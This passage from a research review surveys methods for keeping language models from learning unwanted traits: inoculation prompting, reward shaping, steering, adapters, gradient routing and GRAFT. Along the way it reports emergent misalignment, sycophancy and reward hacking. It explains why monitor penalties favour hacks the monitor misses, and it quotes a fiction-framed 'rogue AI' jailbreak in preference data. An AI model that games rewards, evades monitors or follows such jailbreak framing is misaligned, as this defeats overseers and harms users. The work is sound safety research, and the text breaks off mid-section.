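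They explain these results by saying that training can change the model's general tendencies or tie a behaviour to features of the context. Inoculation reduces the general change, but some of what the model still learns may become tied to the training prompt and similar prompts. Unlike gradient routing, which confines unwanted learning to chosen parameters, inoculation leaves it tied to a context that the developer cannot simply delete.

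This complicates the choice of prompt. Wichers and colleagues recommend the prompt that most strongly brings out the trait before training. But Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the prompts that best prevented emergent misalignment were also the ones that most strongly triggered it after training.

### Training on the model's own answers

MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on responses the models had written themselves, as is usual in RL, while most of the experiments on conditional misalignment used responses from other sources. To test whether this difference mattered, Dubiński and colleagues told models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then used the answers as training data with the same instruction in the training prompt. They trained each model either on its own answers or on another model's, then asked it general questions with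 the training prompt in place.

| Model | Misaligned after training on another model's answers | Misaligned after training on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

The GPT-4.1 runs used a different prompt from the other two models, so the rows are not directly comparable. Training on its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a lot but made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B. When the researchers filtered the answers differently, Qwen3-32B did benefit, with 2.3% of its answers misaligned compared with 11.5%.

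They looked for a more gradual pattern by collecting wrong answers from five models and ranking them by how likely the model being trained was to produce them. When trained on the most likely answers, inoculated DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 0.2% of the time under the training prompt. With less likely answers, the rate rose as high as 8.7%. Without inoculation, it was between 17.9% and 24.9%. This supports the idea that the misalignment comes from whatever the model still has to learn once the instruction is in place. If the instruction already makes a response likely, the model learns less from the update, so there is less for it to associate with the prompt.

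Reasoning also seemed to help. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers from Qwen3-32B, along with the reasoning Qwen3-32B had written before each answer. Under the training prompt, 3.1% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 18.4% when Qwen3-32B had answered without reasoning. A written explanation, such as a note that the user wants a wrong answer, may give the model another harmless account of the behaviour. However, the rate was 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers, so the explanation can account for only part of the improvement.

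These conditions may help explain why inoculation worked well in Anthropic's RL. But the trivia experiments only imitate parts of RL, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test for conditional misalignment after a full RL run.

### Giving the context a new name

The words in an ordinary inoculation prompt also appear in many other prompts, which can then bring the trait back. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by using a new token that no user would type. A meaningless token does not inoculate a model, so they first taught the model the token's meaning in midtraining, a stage between original training and post-training.

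The researchers trained NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super base model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. These described AI systems that behave unsafely for research purposes when the new token is present and behave well otherwise. After some ordinary chat training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 pieces of risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. Some versions of the advice were in German, Shakespearean English or another distinctive style, to test whether the model would still pick up harmless traits.

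Without the token, the model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had neither the special midtraining nor the token. On six broader tests of misalignment, the average fell from 0.41 to 0.17. The same system prompt did not help without the midtraining, so the improvement depended on what the model had learned about the token. The model also kept much of the writing style. Documents about rogue or misused AI also provided some protection, although they did not focus on risky advice.

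Even so, ordinary inoculation prompting did better, with less risky advice, similar results on the broader tests, and better learning of the harmless styles. The results also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. And the new token did not fully contain the trait, because prompts that resembled the rest of the training prompt increased misalignment even without it. Preventing the model from writing the token would therefore not fully prevent misalignment, since users could still write about similar subjects.

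### Predicting which prompts are dangerous

If a developer cannot prevent the trait from returning, it would help to know which prompts to test. A natural guess is that the prompts most likely to bring it back are those that read most like the training prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compares that guess with a measure based on the model's activations.

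The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on five datasets of bad advice, using an inoculation prompt. On average, 1.2% of the smaller model's answers were misaligned with no system prompt, compared with 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. The researchers then tried other system prompts and recorded the activations just before the model began each answer. They measured the cosine similarity between these activations and the average activations on the training examples.

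| Trait and model | Rank correlation using activations | Rank correlation using prompt text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the measure ranked the prompts perfectly by how strongly they brought the trait back. For capital letters, similarity of wording ranked the prompts worse than chance, perhaps because a prompt that forbids capitals is worded much like one that asks for them. The activation measure had an advantage because Kwon and colleagues chose the layer at which it predicted best.

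A developer who has used inoculation already has the training prompt and examples, so this check would be easy to run. The developer could rank thousands of realistic prompts without generating any answers, then test the highest-ranked ones. The check would miss any trigger that was not among those prompts. The results are also only correlations, so they do not show that moving the activations away from the training context would stop the trait from returning.

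## Subtracting an unwanted concept from the training signal

Inoculation prompting and preventative steering supply an unwanted trait during training, so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. Bhalla and colleagues explain mathematically why this should work. They treat the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, and each method as a way of subtracting the unwanted concept's score. Their account also suggests a more direct method, reward shaping, in which the developer measures how strongly a response expresses the unwanted concept and subtracts that measurement from the reward.

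### The best policy under a penalty

RL on language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training program then tries to maximise

(average of r(x, y)) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ the starting or base model, r(x, y) the reward for response y to prompt x, and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible π has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

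Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, takes only a few lines. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the responses the new model writes, so the objective is the average of r − β log(π/π₀). Rearranging the formula for π* gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

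β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the formula as a Bayesian update. The base model's probability for each response is the prior, and the reward is evidence that raises or lowers it. This kind of training therefore multiplies probabilities the model already has. If a trait appears in one response in a million and the reward multiplies its odds by 100, it still appears in only about one in 10,000.

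Now suppose the reward is a sum of scores for different concepts, such as correctness and bold text. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so each concept multiplies a response's probability by its own factor. To remove the factor for an unwanted concept, the developer replaces the reward with

r′ = r − λs

where s is the concept's score and λ sets how much of it to subtract. The score can be the activation of an SAE feature, the projection of the activations onto a steering vector, or the raw output of a probe. With λ = 1 and an accurate score, the concept's factor disappears. A larger λ discourages the concept, and a negative one amplifies it.

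### A worked example

Suppose β is 1 and a model can answer a question in four ways. The reward adds ln 4 for a correct answer and ln 3 for bold text, so it multiplies the weight of correct answers by 4 and that of bold answers by 3.

| Response | Base probability | Weight under the full reward | Resulting probability | Weight without the bold term | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
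| Correct, bold | 0.1 | 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Correct, plain | 0.4 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.46 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| Wrong, bold | 0.1 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Training on the full reward raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 80% and the share of bold answers from 20% to 43%. Subtracting the bold term returns bold answers to 20%. Subtracting half the term results in 30% bold answers, and subtracting twice the term results in 8%. Correctness stays at 80% in all three cases.

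The subtraction works this cleanly because the base model is equally likely to use bold text in correct and wrong answers. Suppose instead that the base probabilities, in the same order, are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The model then uses bold in 60% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones.

| | Bold answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 50% |
| Full reward | 76% | 86% |
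| Bold term subtracted | 52% | 80% |
| Bold penalised until it returns to its base rate | 40% | 77% |

After the full subtraction, nothing in the reward favours bold text, yet it still rises from 40% to 52% because rewarding correct answers makes them more common, and they tend to be bold. The developer could subtract about 1.4 times the bold term to bring the rate back to 40%, but that would lower correctness by three percentage points. The choice depends on whether the developer wants to remove the reward for bold text or to stop bold text from increasing, which are the same aim only when boldness and correctness are independent.

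### The same subtraction in preference training

DPO has no explicit reward to subtract from, because it learns directly from pairs of responses. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out what the subtraction becomes in this case. Their unwanted concept was length. They assumed that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), and they wanted the best policy for the reward r − α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and α plays the part of λ. Rearranging the formula for that policy gives

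r = β log(π/π₀) + α|y| + β log Z

When they substitute this into the preference probability, Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. The loss becomes

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

This is the ordinary DPO loss with one extra term, and a developer can replace length with the score for any other concept. The term has a plus sign because the labels still reflect the original reward, including its preference for length. The extra term accounts for the effect of that preference on the labels, and the model has to account for the rest.

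The size of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(z), where z is everything inside σ. At the start of training the bracket is zero, so in ordinary DPO this factor starts at 0.5 for every pair. With the extra term, it falls to 0.12 if the preferred response is longer and the term is +2, and rises to 0.88 if the preferred response is shorter and the term is −2. If the responses are equally long, the term is zero and the subtraction has no immediate effect on that pair.

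Park and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with one dataset of dialogues and one of summaries. The preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues, but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. With the length term, answers stayed much closer in length to those of the model before DPO. A developer can also shorten answers by raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point in every respect. At the same average length, the length term improved the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, compared with raising β. Length is an easy case, though, because a program can count tokens exactly, while scores for most concepts come from classifiers that make mistakes.

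### How filtering, prompting and steering fit the formula

Reward shaping changes the reward r, while the other methods change the data or the base model. In the ideal case, all the methods produce the same policy.

Data filtering removes examples until the unwanted concept no longer predicts which response wins. In the toy example, a bold answer beats an equally correct plain one 75% of the time, because σ(ln 3) = 0.75. Out of 400 such pairs, the bold answer wins 300, so deleting 200 of those wins leaves a dataset in which bold wins half the time. However, the deleted pairs may have contained other, useful lessons. Token filtering is narrower because it excludes from the training loss only the words that express the concept.

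Inoculation prompting changes π₀. If a prompt asking for bold text triples the weight of bold answers, the prompted base model already matches the data's preference for bold, so it only has to learn the preference for correct answers over wrong ones. If what the model learned carries over when the developer removes the prompt, 20% of its answers are bold and 80% are correct. A weaker prompt that multiplies the weight of bold answers by only 1.5 leaves a factor of 2 to learn, and 33% of answers end up bold.

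Bhalla and colleagues express the effect of a prompt as a score:

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, with the prompt) − log π₀(y | x, without it)

A is large for responses that the prompt makes more likely. In DPO, Bhalla and colleagues can add the difference in A between the preferred and rejected responses to the loss, where Park and colleagues put length. Steering works the same way, with the steered model replacing the prompted one. Their approach draws on work by Eric Bigelow and colleagues, who found that a prompt and a steering vector make separate, additive contributions to the log-odds that a model uses a concept.

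The equivalence holds for the best policy, which a real training run only approaches, and it requires each method to isolate the concept perfectly. The methods can therefore produce different models in practice, and in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments they often did.

Related methods change other parts of training. *SteerRM* (2026) removes formatting information from a reward model's activations before the model scores a response. It passes the activations through an SAE, sets the formatting features to zero, and rebuilds the activations, all without further training of the reward model. *VSPO* (2026) adds a concept to the reward in RL. It steers each response in a group by a different amount and gives extra reward in proportion to the steering. Since those amounts are already known, it does not have to measure the concept in the finished text.

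### Traits planted in the data

In their first test, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B: talking about goblins, relentless cheerfulness, refusing to take a position, bureaucratic formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the supervised fine-tuning demonstrations. They also replaced 13,680 preference pairs, about 5% of the total, with new ones in which only the preferred response showed the trait.

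Changing the preference pairs alone did not teach the model a trait it had almost never shown before DPO. The model learned such traits only when the researchers also lowered β and raised the learning rate, which harmed its general ability. The formula for π* would suggest this, since the reward can only multiply an existing probability.

After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, even when the question had nothing to do with them. When asked to explain the disease sarcoidosis to a five-year-old, it described sneaky goblins gathering in the lungs.

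The researchers computed a direction for each trait in the same way as a persona vector, from responses that GPT-4.1-mini wrote with and without the trait. The directions detected the traits very accurately on 200 new prompts, with F1 scores (which count both misses and false alarms) of at least 0.96. The researchers then repeated DPO with reward shaping, activation steering, inoculation prompting or token filtering. All four methods made the traits substantially less common than after ordinary DPO on the altered data. Token filtering was less reliable on broader traits such as formality, which is spread across a whole response and can't be removed by deleting a single word like "goblin".

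With reward shaping, the model gave the five-year-old an explanation about clumps of cells. The researchers also trained a model to hedge excessively, and one printed sample from that work is less reassuring. A user asked for a legal case about forged medical testimony and marijuana. With hedging subtracted, the model named "United States v. Dudley and Stephens", which looks like a garbled reference to an English case about cannibalism at sea. One sample cannot establish that the subtraction caused the mistake, but developers should check for mistakes like it, since some hedges are warranted.

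These experiments were easier than a developer's real task because the researchers knew exactly which trait they had planted, and they used the same language model to plant it and to write the examples for the detector. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's summary of the research, presents the goblin test as validating the whole approach. The test is stronger evidence for removing a known, well-defined trait than for removing a vague one.

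### Formatting

The next experiments used Dolci as its creators released it. DPO on this dataset made Llama-3.1-8B use more bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables. A program can count all five exactly, so Bhalla and colleagues used them to compare many versions of their methods. They tried to reduce one kind of formatting at a time and measured what happened to all five. Their measure was

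recovery = (rate after ordinary DPO − rate after the modified DPO) / (rate after ordinary DPO − rate before DPO)

If bold text appeared in 20% of responses before DPO, 60% after ordinary DPO and 30% after the modified version, the recovery would be 75%. A recovery above 100% means the modified version pushed bold text below its original rate.

Token filtering and reward shaping reduced formatting most consistently, usually with little loss on OLMES, a set of benchmarks for general ability. Results varied a lot with the tool used to score the concept. The researchers tried SAE features, linear probes, difference-of-means directions and attention probes, which can take earlier words into account. They also used small trained modules for steering and text-matching rules for choosing whole examples to delete.

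Every method also changed formatting that the researchers had not targeted. For instance, a linear probe for bold text behaved more like a probe for heavy formatting in general. Suppose such a probe scores bold text at 1 and tables at 0.8. Subtracting ln 3 times the score cancels the factor of 3 for bold text, but it also unintentionally penalises tables, multiplying the weight of an otherwise plain response with a table by 3 to the power −0.8, or about 0.42.

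This problem differs from the one in the correlated example above, where the score was exact and the base model tended to use bold text in correct answers. Here, the score itself mixes several concepts. Better probes might fix that, but they would not fix the correlation in the earlier example.

SAE features had smaller off-target effects, at least for filtering and reward shaping, but they removed less formatting overall. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that both results occur because SAEs split concepts finely. For example, an SAE may have one feature for bold text in Markdown and another for bold text in LaTeX. A developer who subtracts only the first is unlikely to affect tables but will miss bold text in LaTeX.

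The researchers propose that future methods should represent how concepts are related. For example, bold text and tables are kinds of Markdown formatting, which is part of a broader assistant-like style. A developer might want to penalise the whole group, or remove one kind of formatting and keep the rest. One option is to take the score for bold text and subtract whatever a general formatting score would predict, leaving only the part specific to bold. They have not tested this.

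### Refusals

DPO on Dolci also made models more willing to help with harmful requests. In some of the preference pairs responsible, the user framed the harmful request as fiction. In one that Goodfire quotes, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer, and the preferred response complies.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to undo this change in four models: Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3.1-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. For the largest, they used a different preference dataset, Tulu 3, with about 337,000 pairs. They wanted the models to refuse harmful requests more often without refusing more harmless ones, including those that only sound dangerous, and to keep DPO's improvement in general ability.

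Reward shaping was the only method that did this fairly consistently across the four models. Filtering can do no more once it has removed the examples that teach a model to comply. With reward shaping, the developer can keep raising λ to make the model refuse more often than the data alone would teach. Different values of λ give different trade-offs between safety and general ability, and the developer can choose among them.

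Goodfire's summary makes a stronger claim than the paper does. According to Goodfire, its methods improve performance about as much as ordinary DPO, without the loss of safety. Bhalla and colleagues write that reward shaping retains "much of" the improvement in accuracy, and they call it only "relatively" consistent across models.

Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement on refusals, and often none at all, so the researchers left it out of the reported results. They do not explain this result, but a likely reason is that a model with safety training may refuse harmful requests even when prompted to comply. The unwanted lesson here is compliance with those requests, and a prompt can account for it only if it makes the model comply. If the model refuses, the score A would be close to zero, and the model would learn roughly as much from the data as it would without the prompt.

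Activation steering had a stranger problem, because training with it made the model less responsive to steering. The researchers added a refusal direction to the model's activations while training it on the preferred responses, hoping to strengthen refusals. They then steered the trained model with the same direction at different strengths and counted how often it refused. Refusals normally follow an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases, rising slowly, then quickly, and then leveling off. After training with steering, the direction had less effect than before, and so, to a lesser extent, did a fresh direction computed from the trained model.

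They attribute this result to a conflict between the steering and the data. The preferred responses often complied with harmful requests, so training could lower the loss by making the model less sensitive to the refusal direction. This resembles Goodfire's warning about "fighting backprop", since the intervention left the incentive in place and training counteracted it.

The researchers got better results when they added the refusal direction to the rejected responses instead. Many of these were refusals, and DPO was teaching the model to avoid them. Steering toward refusal there was meant to explain away that lesson, whereas the first version was meant to overpower it. The steering direction also kept more of its effect after training, but steering still did not match reward shaping. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a change to the loss can be fitted in any way, while steering at one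 layer forces a particular route and creates pressure to counteract it.

### Behaviours tied to one kind of prompt

The researchers had less success with four behaviours that DPO encouraged only in particular contexts: flattering users who propose speculative physics, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question comes from, and inventing links on sensitive topics. Goodfire reports that in one group of fan-fiction requests, the characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish.

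For each behaviour, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with their methods and reported the best result. Each of the four behaviours was less common on average than after ordinary DPO, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links, and even those did not return to their earlier level. Reporting the best of several methods tends to make results look better than they are, so the three weak results are probably not due to bad luck with one method.

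The researchers tried to remove the questionable fan fiction by deleting examples that contained suspicious wording, but the model still became somewhat more inclined to write such stories. Supervised fine-tuning had already included many more of them. The researchers suggest that other preference pairs, perhaps ones that reward ordinary fan fiction, then strengthened the questionable kind too. This would be the same problem as in the correlated example, with questionable fan fiction in place of bold text.

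A separate problem is that increasing λ only returned the model's general sycophancy to roughly its level before DPO, which was already high. Raising λ more did not reduce sycophancy further, but did lower the model's general ability. In theory, a large enough λ should push any concept below its starting rate.

A possible explanation is that reward shaping changes the DPO loss only on pairs whose two responses have different scores for the concept. Outside the physics examples, the researchers found few pairs in which one response was clearly sycophantic. On most pairs, the extra term would therefore have been close to zero or reflected noise in the score, which a larger λ amplifies. Refusals were easier to influence because many pairs contained one response that refused and one that complied. A developer who wants to reduce a trait that the base model already has may therefore need to add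 pairs whose responses differ in that trait.

Goodfire reaches a similar practical conclusion. It says one of its most urgent goals is to find better ways to correct behaviours tied to a context. It plans to rewrite the training examples that cause these behaviours and check what the new versions would teach before training on them.

### Amplifying a wanted trait

Reversing the sign of λ rewards a concept instead of penalising it. Bhalla and colleagues used this to make Llama-3.1-8B more playful. They computed a direction for playfulness from the model before DPO and rewarded responses that scored highly on it. A language model then rated the results on a scale from 0 to 4, with the model from ordinary DPO fixed at 0. As the reward grew stronger, playfulness rose steadily to a fairly high score, while performance on OLMES fell roughly linearly. The researchers also made the model more poetic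 when users asked for creative writing.

They contrast this with the failure on sycophancy and conclude that the method works when the preference data clearly separates responses with the trait from those without it. But the two tests also differ in that one adds a trait and the other removes a trait the model already has, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

### Independent evidence

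No outside group appears to have repeated Bhalla and colleagues' experiments. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that created Dolci and the Olmo models, published an account of the work that September. The account relies on Goodfire's own results and quotes two of the researchers. It explains that a replication is feasible because Ai2 has released the preference pairs, training recipes and intermediate versions of its models, so another group could start from the same point and change one step. An independent check would be useful because Goodfire is building the methods into Silico, a product it sells to developers.

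The closest outside test, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), covers prompting and steering but not reward shaping. The four researchers work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and three of them helped develop inoculation prompting. They compared several methods in nine experiments on models from five families. In each experiment, the training data showed one trait the model should learn and another it should not.

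They also introduced a method in which they first train a small add-on module, called an adapter, on separate data that shows only the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. Like an inoculation prompt, the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait while the second one learns.

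Three of the experiments used traits that a prompt could not reliably bring out. In one, the model had to learn to write in capital letters without learning hate speech, which its safety training made it refuse to write even when prompted. Another used a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in these experiments, while steering worked in two of the three and adapters worked in all three. This supports the explanation that prompting failed on refusals in Bhalla and colleagues' work because the prompt could not make the models comply.

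In the third experiment, the unwanted skill was a cipher the model did not yet know. Riché and colleagues wanted the model to learn French without learning the cipher, but they trained it only on French text in which the cipher had shifted every letter. When an adapter supplied the cipher during training, the model learned to answer in French and did not reliably learn to encode its answers. A prompt did not prevent it from learning the cipher, because the model could not use the cipher on request.

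Penalising the model for moving away from its original answers on ordinary prompts did worst overall, although similar penalties had performed well in earlier work on emergent misalignment. Riché and colleagues argue that the earlier tests favoured such penalties because the model was supposed to learn only a narrow behaviour, so any method that stops the training from affecting behaviour in other situations would do well. In their experiments, a method had to let the wanted trait carry over to new situations while stopping the unwanted one from doing so.

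Averaged over the nine experiments, adapters gave the best trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. The simplest version suppressed unwanted traits most strongly, and far fewer prompts could bring them back than with inoculation prompting, but it also kept less of the wanted trait. A more complex version, which learns when to apply each adapter, kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training, but more prompts could bring the unwanted trait back.

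## Confining unwanted learning to removable parameters

Riché and colleagues trained their two adapters one after the other, but gradient routing trains the part to discard and the part to keep in a single run. For each example, the training program chooses which parameters the update may change. Examples of unwanted behaviour change only a removable set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training.

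Filtering would be simpler if a developer could find every bad example, but the model still learns from any that the filter misses. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from missed examples seems to collect in the removable parameters too, so the developer may not have to find them all. Most of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Alex Cloud, now at Anthropic, is an author of all four papers that report the main experiments.

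### The first version

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) changed only the backward half of a training step, where backpropagation passes the gradient from the loss back through the network. At chosen connections, they multiplied the gradient by a number that depended on the example. Multiplying by 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and multiplying by 0 blocks it. The model still computes its output in the usual way, so its loss on the example stays the same.

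In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters on web text. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient pass through only one entry of the residual stream in 13 of the 20 layers. After training, that entry also tracked "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted the gradient for those words. Adding a single number to the entry made the model write about California.

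Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that routing a few examples builds features in the chosen region that also help the model predict related text. The model then makes smaller errors on that text, so training is less likely to build the same features elsewhere.

Researchers tested whether absorption could make up for missing labels. They trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from those that mentioned trees or forests, which made up a fifth of the data. During training, they routed the labelled tree stories to extra neurons, which they later deleted. When only some of the tree stories had labels, this removed more of what the model learned from tree stories than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data did. It also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data.

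An alternative design gave tree stories and other stories entirely separate modules. It worked only when every tree story had a label. Unlabelled tree stories never passed through the tree module, so it could not absorb anything from them.

Deleting parameters can severely damage a model at first. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the learning from 20 virology-related words to chosen neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on virology text. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and briefly tried to reteach it virology. The loss ended 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text.

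The same paper tests a small version of a problem that later work on reward hacking took up. The researchers wanted an agent on a five-by-five grid to finish at a diamond rather than a ghost. They could tell which one it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could see which episodes those were. When they penalised it for reaching ghosts in those episodes, it learned to avoid ghosts there and go to nearby ghosts in the others.

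With gradient routing, supervised episodes updated either a diamond module or a ghost module, and the other episodes updated the whole network. The researchers then used only the diamond module, which did about as well with 5% supervision as the alternatives did with six times as much.

### Removing knowledge during pretraining

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied the idea to knowledge that a developer might not want a model to have. The first version blocked gradients at the activations, which also distorts the gradients that reach earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues instead computed every gradient normally and then set those for the shared parameters to zero. They also trained the model to work without the removable parameters.

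| Label on the text | Removable parameters while the model runs | What the update changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | On | Removable parameters only |
| Safe | Set to zero | Shared parameters only |
| No label | On | All parameters |

Researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. To measure how much it retained from Spanish text that had not been labelled, they compared it with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers deleted the removable parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage into the shared parameters was therefore equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish, whereas with filtering the shared parameters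 would have learned from all of it.

Leakage stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. It also fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though these models are tiny.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring the gradients that unlabelled text would produce. Spanish text produced gradients mostly in the removable parameters, and English text mostly in the shared ones. However, the gradients in the shared parameters were similar in size for both languages, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that a gradient's direction matters as well as its size.

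They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, where articles on other subjects also contain some biology. At any given level of general knowledge, their model retained less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. The method used about 5% more computing. The removal was also hard to undo. Restoring the knowledge took 350 steps of retraining on biology, as many as for a model trained with the strictest filter. It took only 50 steps when a standard method had been used to suppress the knowledge after training.

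Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled the approach to five billion parameters, with a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When all the data had labels, their method and a simpler one, which trained an add-on for each subject after the main run, both roughly matched filtering in what the model kept and lost. The routed modules combined better, though. The model did as well on a subject with all four modules on as with one, whereas it generally got worse when the researchers switched on more than one add-on.

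Routing also did better than filtering and the add-ons when Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss on a subject the developer wanted to remove. Routing scored 0.60, while filtering and the add-ons both scored 0.85 (lower is better). They attribute this to absorption but did not test that explanation. They also don't know whether later instruction training or RL would preserve the separation between modules.

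### How GRAFT trains a model

Ward and colleagues applied gradient routing to post-training. Their method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), targets reward hacking when a monitor detects some forms of it and always misses others.

They freeze the original model and add two small, equal-sized sets of neurons to every layer, the kept adapter and the removable adapter. Together, the adapters add about 0.7% to the size of their eight-billion-parameter model. Neither affects the output at first.

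Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at each task with both adapters on, and the grader scores them.
2. The monitor flags the attempts in which it recognises hacking.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the removable adapter, with twice the usual strength.
4. The model also writes attempts at a separate set of tasks with only the kept adapter on, and these update only the kept adapter.

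After the last step, the developer deletes the removable adapter. Leaving out the optimiser's corrections, the two updates are

kept adapter: (unflagged attempts) + (separate tasks)

removable adapter: (unflagged attempts) + 2 × (flagged attempts)

The doubling keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. A flagged attempt updates one adapter instead of two, so without the doubling it would change the model about half as much as an unflagged attempt with the same reward. Training would then favour hacks that the monitor misses.

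The separate tasks, which Ward and colleagues call the anchor environment, train the model in the form people will use. Without them, the kept adapter would only ever work alongside the removable one. Ideally, the model cannot cheat on these tasks.

GRAFT also changes how GRPO compares attempts by subtracting the average reward of the unflagged attempts instead of the average for the whole group. Suppose a group contains two honest attempts and two hacks, and the monitor flags both hacks.

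| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus the group average (0.75) | Reward minus the unflagged average (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| First flagged hack | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Second flagged hack | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |

The kept adapter learns only from the two honest attempts. With the group average, their values add up to −0.5, so training would mostly push the kept adapter away from what it had just done. With the unflagged average, the values add up to zero, and the correct attempt gets as much weight as the wrong one.

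### Why routing weakens the incentive to evade the monitor

Developers usually use a monitor to lower the reward of every attempt it flags. Suppose hacks earn a reward of 1, honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, and the developer subtracts 2 from the reward of each flagged attempt.

| Kind of attempt | Average reward with the penalty | Average reward with routing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.4 | 0.4 |
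| Hack that the monitor flags | −1 | 1 |
| Hack that the monitor misses | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, a model earns the most reward by hacking in a way the monitor misses. A larger penalty lowers the reward for flagged hacks but doesn't change which strategy is best. With routing, flagged and missed hacks earn the same reward, so a model that has learned the flagged kind gains nothing by switching to the other.

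Routing leaves the reward for hacking in place. A hack that the monitor misses earns full reward and updates both adapters, including the one the developer keeps. GRAFT therefore depends on such hacks being rare or having little effect on the kept adapter.

### Results in reinforcement learning

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it answered in code. The grader also gave full reward for three kinds of cheating, and the monitor flagged every case of one kind and none of the other two. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model so that it cheated in 4.7% of its attempts, which made it more likely to discover cheating during RL.

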